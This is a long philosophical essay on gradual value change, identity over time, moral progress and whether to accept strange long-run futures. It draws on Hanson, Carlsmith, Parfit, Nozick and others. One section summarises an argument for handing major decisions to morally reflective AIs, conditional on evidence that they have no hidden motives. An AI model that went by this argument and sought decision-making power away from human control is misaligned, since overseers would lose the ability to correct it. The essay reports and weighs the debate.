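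White's alternative solution is that the man should act on a plan that would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. Someone who faced a single choice between settings 300 and 301 could reasonably take the money, but the same choice can be wrong for a man who has already taken it 300 times. If White is right, a society has to judge each step partly by the steps before it and ask what limits would have been reasonable to set at the start. It can't answer that question without some view of which destinations are bad, so it needs an outcome standard as well as a process standard.

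### From torture to mosquito bites

The self-torturer's trouble might come from something peculiar to electric shocks or from his inability to feel small differences. *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), by the philosopher Larry Temkin, describes a case with neither feature.

Most people think four years of pain slightly less intense than torture would be worse than two years of torture. Eight years of still milder pain seems worse again. If the pain keeps getting longer and milder, it eventually amounts to an extra mosquito bite a month throughout an immensely long life. After twenty doublings, that life has to last more than two million years. If "worse than" carries over along the whole series, the mosquito bites are worse than the torture, which almost nobody believes.

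Temkin thinks that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration determines which of two pains is worse when they are almost equally intense, but it hardly matters when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite. He argues that we may therefore have to give up the assumption that "better than" is transitive.

Many philosophers would rather keep that assumption and reject one of the comparisons between neighbours. Derek Parfit took a different approach to a similar series of imaginary populations, each larger than the last but with slightly worse-off members. He argued that some neighbours are only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Small imprecise differences can then add up to a large and definite one.

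On any of these views, approving each exchange does not amount to approving the whole series. A country might give up a little privacy every ten years for a little more safety, and each exchange might be reasonable. But to judge whether they would be right to exchange the privacy they had at the beginning for the safety they have after a century, its citizens have to compare the beginning and the end directly.

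### Does an unbroken chain matter?

The pains in Temkin's example are separate possibilities, whereas each generation in a society raises the next. A defender of gradual change could say that this connection makes the distant future ours in a way that an alien civilisation would not be.

According to Lantz, Aaronson made this kind of comparison between his present and past selves. He has very little in common with his two-year-old self, who knew nothing about quantum computing or most of the other things he values. But he can identify with himself at thirty, who could identify with himself at twenty, and so on back to the two-year-old.

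The philosopher David Lewis described a much longer chain in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He imagined the memories and character of the biblical Methuselah slowly giving way to new ones over his 969 years. At 100 Methuselah still remembers his childhood, but by 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20. His opinions at 90 have almost vanished by 220, and his opinions at 220 have almost vanished by 350. He never changes suddenly, but when he dies he shares almost nothing with the young man he was.

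Philosophers would say that the old Methuselah is continuous with the young one but barely connected to him. Two stages of a life are connected if they share direct links, such as a memory, an ambition or a character trait. They are continuous if a series of overlapping connections joins them. Aaronson's chain shows that he is continuous with his two-year-old self, but it is little evidence of how much of the child is left. If each generation changed 1 per cent of the values it inherited, a society 229 generations from now would be fully continuous with ours but would keep only a tenth of our values.

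Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense view that what matters in survival is being the same person. But identity is all or nothing, while mental links can be a matter of degree, as Uzquiano points out in lecture notes on Lewis's paper *Survival and Identity*. Lewis therefore counted Methuselah as many overlapping people. He chose 137 years, more or less arbitrarily, as the longest any of them could last.

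Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, replied that continuity and connectedness matter in themselves, and that identity matters only because it usually comes with them. He later imagined surgeons replacing some or all of his cells with copies of the film star Greta Garbo's. If they replace 1 per cent, he survives, and if they replace them all, the person who wakes up is Garbo. Parfit thought it absurd that a single cell could decide which of them woke up. He argued that once we know how many cells the surgeons replaced and what the patient remembers, there may be no further fact about whether the patient is still Parfit.

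Whether a distant society would still be ours may be an empty question for the same reason. We can ask instead which of our concerns its members would share, and how strongly. Parfit also thought that people can reasonably care less about their own distant future, because fewer connections remain. Someone could take the same view of distant descendants, seeing them as neither complete strangers nor simply more of us.

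A future with few connections to the present need not be bad. Lewis's Methuselah becomes wiser as he ages, so he is probably better off without many of his early opinions. A two-year-old also loses most of what he cares about as he grows up, and his parents usually welcome the change.

Hanson and Aaronson disagreed about where the chain would break. Aaronson thought an AI system rapidly improving itself could break it. Hanson thought people were really objecting to a line between human minds and all others. Methuselah's case makes this dispute less important, because even an unbroken chain guarantees very little about its far end.

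### Just steps from a just beginning

Step-by-step approval would be much safer if each step fully preserved some valuable feature. Nozick thought that justice in property worked this way. *Just Transfer* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, quotes his principle: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." Nozick compared it to logic, where valid inferences from true statements always lead to a true conclusion, however many inferences there are and however surprising the conclusion looks.

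This is the strongest model for a process standard, because a just step involves no loss of justice, however small, that could add up over many steps. Nozick's best-known example is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. People start with whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks is fair, and a million of them each pay 25 cents to watch him play. Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way.

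The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered that the fans may not have chosen the result. Each of them wanted to see Chamberlain play more than they wanted 25 cents, but they may not have thought about the power his wealth could give him over other people. Children not yet born will also grow up in the less equal society, though they took no part in the exchanges that produced it.

Cohen also argued that innocent mistakes can produce injustice without any unjust step. Suppose you sell someone a diamond cheaply because you both think it is glass. If the buyer discovers what it is and keeps it, few people would say that justice has been fully served, although nobody lied or used force. A commenter on *Just Transfer* suggests that the buyer does wrong by keeping the stone once they know. This reply works only if someone discovers the mistake. In the post's example, two people comparing stones accidentally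 go home with each other's, and the wrong person would have the diamond even if neither ever found out.

Nozick could require that everyone understand what they are exchanging. *Just Transfer* replies that his principle would then no longer justify real markets, where ignorance and accidents are common. Nozick's supporters can fairly answer that nobody could buy a loaf of bread if they first had to know its effect on society a century later. But ignorance may excuse the shopper without giving us a reason to accept everything that millions of purchases eventually bring about.

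The comparison with logic also holds only if every step is perfect. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being free of fraud, coercion and serious error, and the chances are independent, a series of 69 steps has about an even chance of containing a bad one. Nobody can check 5,000 years of transactions the way mathematicians can check a long proof, line by line. History also did not begin from a just situation. Nozick accepted that past injustices call for some correction, but he did not work out what that would involve.

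### Forgetting what was there before

Step-by-step approval also depends on people judging each step well. A common reason they don't is that their idea of what is normal shifts over time. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. They measure losses from that point, and the next generation starts again from a smaller stock. If a stock falls by 20 per cent in each of five generations, each generation sees only a moderate decline, but about a third of the original stock remains.

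Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found this pattern when they interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Some old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the young ones had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

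Quinn's self-torturer could turn the dial back to 0 for a few minutes and feel the difference, a protection that these fishers lacked. Written records, old photographs and museums give a society a weaker form of this protection. They can correct errors in both directions, since people forget how bad things were as well as how good. For example, a parent who has never known a child to die of measles may see little reason to vaccinate.

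A second problem is that people's wants change to fit what they can have, and good records would not solve it. The social theorist Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour, and he no longer wants them even though he remembers them.

Elster distinguished adapting to circumstances from learning. Suppose a woman who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she has learned something about cities, she should still prefer them after she moves back to the countryside. If she soon prefers the countryside again, she was probably only adjusting to wherever she had to live. This test requires going back, which a society can't do if it has permanently lost its privacy, its wild places or its small towns. Nobody will know whether its later generations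 discovered that they didn't need these things or just stopped wanting what they couldn't have.

In a conversation with Hanson, Aaronson guessed that Plato, brought to the present, would be disoriented at first but might find it ordinary after ten years. By then Plato might have heard good arguments for ending slavery, or he might have got used to living without slaves. Ten years in a worse society could also have made that society seem ordinary to him, just as people today tend to approve of the world that taught them their values. How much such approval should count is a larger question.

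### Fences

Scott Alexander described a remedy in his 2012 LessWrong essay *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes*. In his main example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might have thought it wise to stop after five pills, but with each pill he cares less about non-violence when he decides whether to take the next.

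Gandhi's case resembles that of successive generations more closely than Quinn's does. The self-torturer hates pain as much at setting 900 as he did at the start, so he can regret what he has done. But Gandhi may regret nothing after enough pills, because he loses the values that would have made him stop.

Alexander advises choosing a limit early and committing to it while the wish to keep it is still strong. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot talk to each other can often coordinate on an option that stands out. Two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed where or when might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. A limit that stands out is likewise easier to defend than one slightly further along, because once people have moved it a little, they have no obvious reason not to move it again.

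Research on human embryos is a real case. An embryo develops continuously, so any limit on how long scientists may keep one alive in the laboratory is partly arbitrary. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed fourteen days, roughly when the first trace of the future spine appears and when an embryo can no longer split into twins. Britain made this limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

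The limit lasted for decades, but for most of that time nobody had the means to break it. Then, in 2016, two teams reported growing human embryos for twelve or thirteen days. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going past the limit and recommended that proposals go through a special review. People made that decision openly and argued about it, which might not have happened if the limit had crept up by a day every year.

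Fixed limits also preserve mistakes. Medieval Europeans had a clear rule against lending money at interest, and for a long time it hampered ordinary business or forced people to disguise it. People who set a limit for later generations have to weigh the risk that values will drift against the risk that they are wrong themselves. A reasonable compromise is a limit that later generations can move only after a long public debate, though if their values have changed enough, they may not want to hold that debate.

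### What slowness is worth in itself

Slower change can be better for the people who live through it, even if it ends in the same place. In 1995 the British Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages between 2010 and 2020. A woman who was 35 at the time had 25 years to save more or plan to work longer. If Parliament had made the same change overnight, a woman of 59 who had already given up her job could have lost five years' income with no chance to prepare.

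Those years of warning helped only the women who knew about the change. Many said later that nobody had told them, and in 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to write to them. Warning has moral value because it gives people time to object, adjust their plans or leave. People who don't know what is coming can't do any of these. Those who know but whose objections have no effect can only adjust or leave, and they may have nowhere to go if the change is worldwide.

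Slowness can also discourage people from objecting. For *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), the journalist Milton Mayer interviewed Germans about life under the Nazis. A language scholar told him that each measure was only a little worse than the one before, so people kept waiting for one great shock that would make everyone resist together. The scholar thought that enough people would have been shocked if the worst measures had come immediately after the first and smallest. People living through a slow change therefore need to agree early about what they would refuse to accept.

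Aaronson preferred slow change mainly because it gives people a chance to influence what replaces them. People alive during the change therefore have a good reason to want it slow, and a legitimate complaint if someone rushes it. The speed matters much less to anyone born afterwards, because a child born in 2300 will have the same life in the same world whether that world took ten years to arrive or two hundred.

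## Whose values should judge a future very unlike the present?

A child born in 2300 will probably grow up thinking the world is mostly right, even if that world would horrify people today. Anyone who judges it by what it contains has to decide whose values to use. Hanson thinks people today should be slow to use their own. He argues that their ancestors would have rejected much of the present, and that it is fortunate they never got the chance.

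### The argument from ancestors

Hanson has made this argument in blog posts, articles and recorded conversations. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Values changed greatly when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming.
2. If people in the earlier eras had seen what was coming, most would have voted against much of it.
3. People today are glad that their ancestors did not stop these changes.
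4. So people today should allow their descendants the same freedom.

Hanson writes in *How Culturally Plastic?* that farming brought marriage, property, war and inequality, and left less room for art, leisure and travel, all of which went against forager values. A peasant of a thousand years ago might have felt the same about a world where ordinary people choose their rulers, spend fifteen years at school, care little about religion and have sex outside marriage.

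Some critics doubt that people would ever accept life as ems, and Hanson answers that new ways of life have overcome such resistance before. Most countries might ban scanning living brains, but a few that allowed it could grow so fast that the rest would give in.

Earlier people did sometimes vote on such changes. In 1959 about two-thirds of Swiss men voting in a referendum rejected women's suffrage in national elections, and in 1971 about two-thirds accepted it. This supports Hanson's view that people often oppose changes that they or their children later welcome. But the Swiss could vote again, so the first vote delayed the change by only twelve years. Hanson worries more about a refusal that nobody could reverse. According to Lantz, Hanson told Katja Grace that he fears a worldwide agreement to hold back technology, after which humanity would stay in the solar system and slowly decay.

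In his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson extends the argument to artificial minds. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, which for at least ten thousand years has mostly meant culture rather than DNA. People are giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and he expects those systems to pass them on to the AIs they help build. He therefore counts AIs as descendants, and says that fighting descendants because they are strange is a huge evolutionary mistake. He compares doing so to forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that people in space will outnumber those who stayed.

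This argument shows at most which attitudes will spread. A monk who has no children and leaves no writings may have lived well, even though natural selection does not favour his way of life. The argument also relies on AIs keeping the tendencies that made them count as descendants, but Hanson himself expects them to change a great deal.

### Do values follow energy?

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris (2015) argues that values changed because the way people get their energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind rewards its own values. Farming needs many workers doing different jobs, so societies whose members accepted rank and obeyed orders tended to outlast others. Industry works best when people can move to whatever job suits them, so a society that holds back talented people because of their sex or their parents falls behind. Morris summarises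 the typical attitudes roughly as follows.

| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Unequal wealth | Bad | Good | Acceptable up to a point |
| Male dominance | Acceptable up to a point | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Often acceptable | Less acceptable | Bad |

*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes people becoming less tolerant of violence at each stage, while their tolerance of hierarchy tended to rise with farming and fall with fossil fuels. A forager might therefore find a modern democracy less strange than a medieval kingdom. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson suggests that social pressure once made people behave like farmers, and that this pressure weakens as people grow richer. If so, attitudes should keep moving away from those of farmers while wealth keeps growing, but ems on subsistence wages might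 move back towards them.

Several critics think Morris's three types hide too much. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that the classicist Richard Seaford offered classical Athens as a farming society that does not fit the type, and that the historian Jonathan Spence thought the account gave no sense of what life in these societies was like. Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much simplification a problem requires.

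Pitetti sides with the critics. On a research trip to Kenya, Morris was determined not to employ local people as servants, but he soon found that he had to pay women to fetch water and cook. He took this as evidence that a farming society requires different values. Pitetti answers that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, and that Morris was already living off the labour of people in poorer countries before the trip made this harder to overlook.

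In her reply to Morris, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values a society holds from the values people ought to hold. Morris may explain why farmers approved of kings without showing that they were right to. People also can't easily hold a value while thinking of it only as something that suits their economy. Someone who believed fairness was just a habit that helps factories run would have little reason to be fair when it didn't help.

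If Morris is right, modern people's hatred of slavery and ancient people's acceptance of it have the same kind of cause, so neither group can treat its own confidence as evidence that it is right. Morris also thinks new ways of getting energy may make today's most cherished values useless. That is a reason to expect those values to fade, but not to welcome their loss.

### Would our ancestors approve on reflection?

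Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on how far people should try to control the future, replies that being glad about the past proves very little, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If people today accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had prevented it.

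Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the ancestors themselves would approve, after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Suppose someone could explain to him why he was wrong, and he came to agree. If he had prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. People today would likewise have a good reason not to lock in their values, as long as they can expect future values to change for reasons that they too would accept.

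Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values changed. According to Lantz, Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that people mostly go along with the world as it changes around them. If that is right, the ancient Greeks might be horrified by the present even after hearing every argument for it. Copying their restraint would then mean allowing a future that would still horrify us after we had heard all the arguments for it. Carlsmith says that anyone who recommends this needs some other reason for doing so.

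One reason Hanson gives is fairness. He told Grace that descendants should be able to choose what they become, as people today do. But our ancestors mostly had no idea what was coming and no way to stop it, so they didn't give up control as a favour that people today could pass on. Hanson's other reason, that only a dangerous kind of world government could control long-run change, is stronger, but it would apply even if the future were going to be terrible.

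Mowshowitz doubts that ancient people would reject us. He thinks an average Greek or Egyptian would be shocked at first, then appreciate the longer lives, better houses and freedom from disease, and on reflection endorse most modern values. Hanson lists changes that might still upset them: people have abandoned the old gods, answer back to authority, neglect their elders and family lines, and put romance before duty. Mowshowitz replies that many of the old attitudes were means to an end. People worshipped Apollo partly because they expected something in return, and might stop if they learned that worship made no difference. Hanson answers that most people don't think of their feelings about marriage, war or death that way.

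We can't ask ancient Greeks what they think of the present, but some people have lived in two very different societies and chosen between them. In 1753 Benjamin Franklin wrote that Native American children raised by colonists often returned to their own people for good after a single visit. He also wrote that colonists who were captured young by Native Americans and later ransomed often escaped back to their captors. Franklin may have exaggerated, but his account suggests that people who know an older and a newer way of life don't always prefer the newer one. It also suggests that people can become attached to a way of life their parents would have feared, as Mowshowitz expects.

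Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC. He does not extend this trust to AI, because he bases it on features that biological humans share. Hanson thinks that AIs will start out with human habits and arguments, so they may develop in similar ways. If Mowshowitz is right, the ancestors' likely approval is a reason to trust human descendants but is weak evidence about other kinds of descendants.

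### Defending values that are only ours

Alexander doesn't think his values need the approval of his ancestors or descendants. In his Slate Star Codex review, he criticises people who approve in advance of whatever future people will value because their own ancestors were wrong about race and religion. He suspects that they are only imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He once read a science-fiction story about a society where rape was legal and opposing it was considered bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining this, but anyone who approved of all future values would have to approve of that society too.

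Alexander accepts that he would have had different values if he had been born elsewhere, but doesn't see why that should make him give up the ones he has. Similarly, a mother who had conceived a month later would have had a different child, but that is no reason for her to love the one she has any less. But a slave owner could defend his values the same way. Loyalty to one's own values can explain why a person fights for them, but it doesn't give people with other values a reason to yield.

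Alexander fears that competition would change ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. Employers could give these software minds the equivalent of stimulants without harming a body, or control the part of the mind that makes things feel rewarding. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander undervalues people who are absorbed in their work. Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays, so he is just the kind of person an em employer would want to copy.

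Hanson also thinks productive ems would keep much of human nature. Workers who take breaks get more done, letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love helps them form lasting relationships. Because these traits evolved to be useful, he expects competition to adapt rather than remove them.

In this answer, Hanson tries to show that em life would contain things Alexander already respects, so he judges the future by present values and doesn't rely on the argument from ancestors. He makes a reasonable case for the early em era, since people today admire many workaholics. But he offers no long-term assurances, and his argument gives reason to expect love and daydreaming only for as long as they are useful.

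### Attachment and status quo bias

People who dislike strange futures may simply be biased towards what they have. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, though Knetsch had assigned the gifts arbitrarily.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord devised a way to detect this bias in moral arguments. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is best. There may be a good explanation, such as the cost or danger of changing, but without one the objection probably comes from bias.

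Many critics of the em world would pass this test. They think ems would work too much, but they would be happy for people to work less than they do now, so they are not just defending the present amount. The test is harder to apply to the complaint that future people will be too different from us. Any change from the present makes people more different from us, so there is no opposite change to ask about.

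Bostrom and Ord also describe a harder case. A poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and scientists prevent this with a treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison wears off, and people will become cleverer than before unless someone deliberately stops it. Anyone who would let this happen but opposed raising intelligence directly should ask why. A similar test for ems would be to suppose that people had always lived as software, and ask whether they would want to move into bodies that age. They would probably refuse, but they would have the values of ems. In the poison case, the same people with much the same values judge both changes, which makes their answer more informative.

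G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that some attachment to what exists is reasonable. He thought a museum would be wrong to destroy a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one, as someone who wanted only to maximise value would do. In his view, people have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing as well as a reason to want its kind of value in the world. He allowed that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement, and as a socialist he did not want to preserve injustice.

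Hanson had asked why someone who accepts losing a favourite song, as long as music survives, should not also accept losing music itself. Cohen could answer that the song matters too, even if something equally good replaces it. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that some of what psychologists call status quo bias may be reasonable attachment to valuable things that already exist.

But Cohen's view gives people in every era the same reason to keep what they have. Ems could use it to defend em life, as farmers could have used it against factories. His view also applies more clearly to existing things, such as a language or a forest, than to what future people should be like.

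### How much agreement should we demand?

Some people think that even a small difference in values could make the future disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one could make the future worthless. For example, a powerful being that valued happiness but had no sense of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever.

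Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, objects that other people may fail this standard too. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible may agree about hospitals and charity today, but if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with joy and the second might empty it. Even a person's own later self would fail a strict enough standard, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change what that person wants.

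How much a small difference in values matters depends on how the disagreement is spread across possible futures. Suppose two people each score a million futures, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. The future she likes best will score about 4.9 standard deviations above her average. He will on average score it about 4.4 above his, only about a tenth less than his own favourite. If instead they usually agree closely but very occasionally disagree enormously, her favourite will probably be one of those extreme cases, and he may like it no better than a future picked at random.

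Carlsmith does not settle which of these pictures is right. He points instead to how much power a single agent has in the argument. People already live beside others they would never trust to redesign the universe, and they can because nobody has that much power. He therefore thinks the balance of power matters as well as the values of whoever holds it. A balance among beings who care nothing for humans would still leave humans in danger, so those who do care about humans need enough power to protect what they value.

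### C. S. Lewis on power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned about the power that one generation could have over its descendants if it learned to shape their minds as it pleased. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Lewis calls these descendants "weaker, not stronger", because although they might have wonderful machines, they would use them as the earlier generation had decided.

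Lewis thought that teaching values could be legitimate. A Roman father who sincerely believed it was noble to die for his country could teach this to his son, he thought, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. A father who taught it without believing it, because he found it useful for sons to believe, would be treating his son as a farmer treats poultry. Lewis thought the first father was legitimate because he obeyed the same objective moral law that he taught. He concluded that without such a law, anyone who shaped another person's values would be a tyrant.

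Carlsmith thinks this stretches the idea of tyranny too far. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Creating Bob does not force anything on Alice, who never exists, and Bob is as free to follow his own values as anyone else. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain would be different. For people who already exist, it matters whether they consent and understand what is happening, and whether someone offers them an argument or alters their brains directly.

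But choosing who will exist can still be tyrannical. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, none of whom would complain. This is a problem for Hanson's advice to look at the em era through the eyes of its typical residents, because whoever chooses the residents can make sure they approve.

Carlsmith also denies that leaving values alone is neutral. If people today decline to influence the values of later generations, those values will come from natural selection, accident and whoever still tries to influence them. Natural selection produced parasitic wasps as well as human kindness, so he sees no reason to trust it more than deliberate choice. He still thinks humanity should become far wiser before making any irreversible decision about its long-run future.

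### Progress without a fixed goal

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a way to judge changes in values without assuming that present people are right or knowing where the changes should end. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he compares moral progress to progress in medicine. A cure for tuberculosis is plainly an improvement on having none, even though doctors have no picture of perfect health to work toward. On his account, early humans developed moral rules to reduce the constant conflict that came from living in small groups with limited sympathy for each other, and values progress when they solve such problems better.

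This makes some changes easier to judge. Abolition was progress because slavery harmed people whose complaints the powerful had ignored. Kitcher later suggested looking for unnoticed problems by imagining a discussion that includes everyone affected, uses the best available information, and takes each person's concerns seriously. In such a discussion, daughters could dispute a farmer's claim that their obedience solves the problem of quarrels at home.

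The method works less well when a change affects who is there to complain. Employers in the em world would copy the workers who mind the change least, and might alter the rest until they stopped minding. The problem would then seem to have disappeared, although perhaps the workers would only have lost the ability to object. Kitcher's discussion also gives everyone an equal hearing, which most modern readers will like but a medieval lord would not have, so it relies on some values from the start.

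### If moral truth does not depend on us

The authority of present values depends partly on what moral truth is. Moral realists think some acts would be wrong even if everyone approved of them, just as 7 would be a prime number even if everyone denied it. Anti-realists think values come from the people who hold them. What people should do also depends on how values tend to change.

| Moral truth | How values change | What people today have reason to do |
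|---|---|---|
| Independent of us | Towards the truth | Let values change and protect open inquiry |
| Independent of us | Towards whatever spreads | Trust neither present nor future values much, and look for better ways to find the truth |
| Dependent on us | Towards agreement, if people reflect | Protect reflection and judge futures by what it would endorse |
| Dependent on us | In different directions, even if people reflect | Defend their own values and make deals with others |

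Morris's theory is awkward for realists. If societies came to hold their values because those values helped them survive, it would be a coincidence if the values were also true. The philosopher Sharon Street made a similar argument about biological evolution in 2006. A realist can reply that people also evolved the ability to reason, and can use it to correct their values just as they correct their beliefs about the stars. Carlsmith leans towards anti-realism, but wants people to be able to keep inquiring so that they can find out if he is wrong.

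*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues against preserving current values on either view. Nearly every past society oppressed people on a large scale without seeing anything wrong with it, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no such mistakes. The essay's examples of possible mistakes include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, in future, mistreating enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. Making today's values permanent would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society.

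But Bentham's Bulldog does not want values to drift freely either, because over long periods the values that survive are the ones that spread best. Bentham's Bulldog compares four futures and prefers the last: humans keep control, AIs preserve something like current values, AIs gain power without anyone shaping their values, or AIs that reason carefully about morality make the most important decisions. If there are independent moral truths, these AIs would look for them and act on them. If there are none, they would find a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection. Humans could keep the solar system and run it as they liked.

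According to the essay, before people give AIs such power, they should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, and will keep revising their views. The AIs should also have already made less important decisions well.

The comparison with Egypt has the same weakness as the argument from ancestors, since people with Egyptian values would have approved of the result. The long history of moral mistakes is a better argument, because many of those mistakes rested on false beliefs or a refusal to listen to the people harmed. But human inquiry has corrected some of them. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that inquiry can correct enough of them, partly because people often ignore moral arguments even when they accept them.

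Whether to give AIs control depends heavily on how bad a future under human control would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future that nobody guides by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise, and that a good compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. The unguided future would then have less than 1 per cent of the best one's value. Suppose that giving AIs control would lead either to the best future or to a worthless one. If a future under human control is worth 1 per cent of the best one, AI control is the better choice when its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If the human-controlled future is worth half as much as the best one, that chance must be above 50 per cent.

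### Which kinds of acceptance do these arguments support?

Morris's theory and Hanson's evidence about foragers and farmers support accepting a strange future only in the sense of expecting one. Hanson's argument from ancestors goes further when combined with the danger of worldwide control, giving people a reason not to use force against their descendants' choices. Carlsmith's concern about concentrated power and Lewis's fear of planners also support restraint, though Lewis would still condemn a future that had abandoned the moral law.

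Carlsmith's example of Alice and Bob shows that it can be permissible to influence which values later people have, but the example of the dictator's copies shows that it isn't always. Kitcher's method could justify calling a change permissible, or even good, if the change solved a real problem and everyone affected got a fair hearing. Mowshowitz gives some reason to think that many human futures would be good, while Bentham's Bulldog would expect a strange future to be good only if careful moral reasoning had guided it.

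Alexander and Cohen can expect a strange future, and even decline to fight it, while still regarding it as a loss. The reversal test can show that someone has a poor reason for rejecting a future, but that person may have better reasons, so the test doesn't directly support any of the four kinds of acceptance.

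## Can the long-run future be steered without a plan for where it ends?

Someone who trusts neither blueprints nor unguided change can still try to plan the conditions under which people make changes, and leave the result to them. The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection.

### A long time to think

The philosopher William MacAskill described the long reflection in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend ten thousand years working out what is valuable. Nobody would settle other star systems or rebuild civilisation around one ideal until they had finished. MacAskill thinks this is worth doing because people today are probably making moral mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery.

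He wants people to commit in advance only to things that almost any moral view would welcome, such as greater knowledge and empathy. AI systems could offer moral arguments, but he thinks telling these systems to find out what is right and then do it would be reckless. If people never agreed, they could compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

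Ord's strategy in *The Precipice* is to make humanity safe, then undertake the long reflection, then fulfil humanity's potential. Safety has to come first because even a very low yearly risk adds up over time, as *What is existential security* explains. With a steady risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a ten-thousand-year reflection.

The length of a pause in settling space matters much less than the risk that it never ends. In a discussion of his 2021 post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that each year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, a pause of ten thousand years would lose 0.001 per cent. If a permanent pause lost nearly everything, even a 1 per cent chance of one would mean an expected loss about a thousand times as large.

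### Why Hanson thinks the pause might never end

Hanson attacked the proposal in 2021, in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. His argument runs as follows.

1. People's ordinary choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost.
2. Anyone who wants to prevent irreversible change therefore has to control ordinary choices as well as a few dramatic ones.
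3. Doing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. It would amount to a world government.
4. People who grew up in such a world would come to see its stillness as proper, even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it for ever.

The spread of cars is an example of the first step. American families bought them one at a time, and businesses and home builders gradually moved to places that people could reach only by road. Americans could legally go back to trains and trams, but they would have to rebuild most of their cities.

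Hanson drew partly on Felix Stocker's essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which raises a problem about the order of events. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But creating either is the kind of choice that people wanted to postpone until they had reflected. MacAskill also allowed that people might enhance their intelligence before they began reflecting, which they could hardly do without deciding what humans should become.

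Stocker also doubts that a pause would last. Anyone who expects a large reward for reaching other stars first has a reason to break it, and the more likely a breach seems, the less reason others have to wait. If any one of 200 countries could end the pause on its own, each country's chance of doing so in a given year could be no higher than about one in three million for the pause to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone comply.

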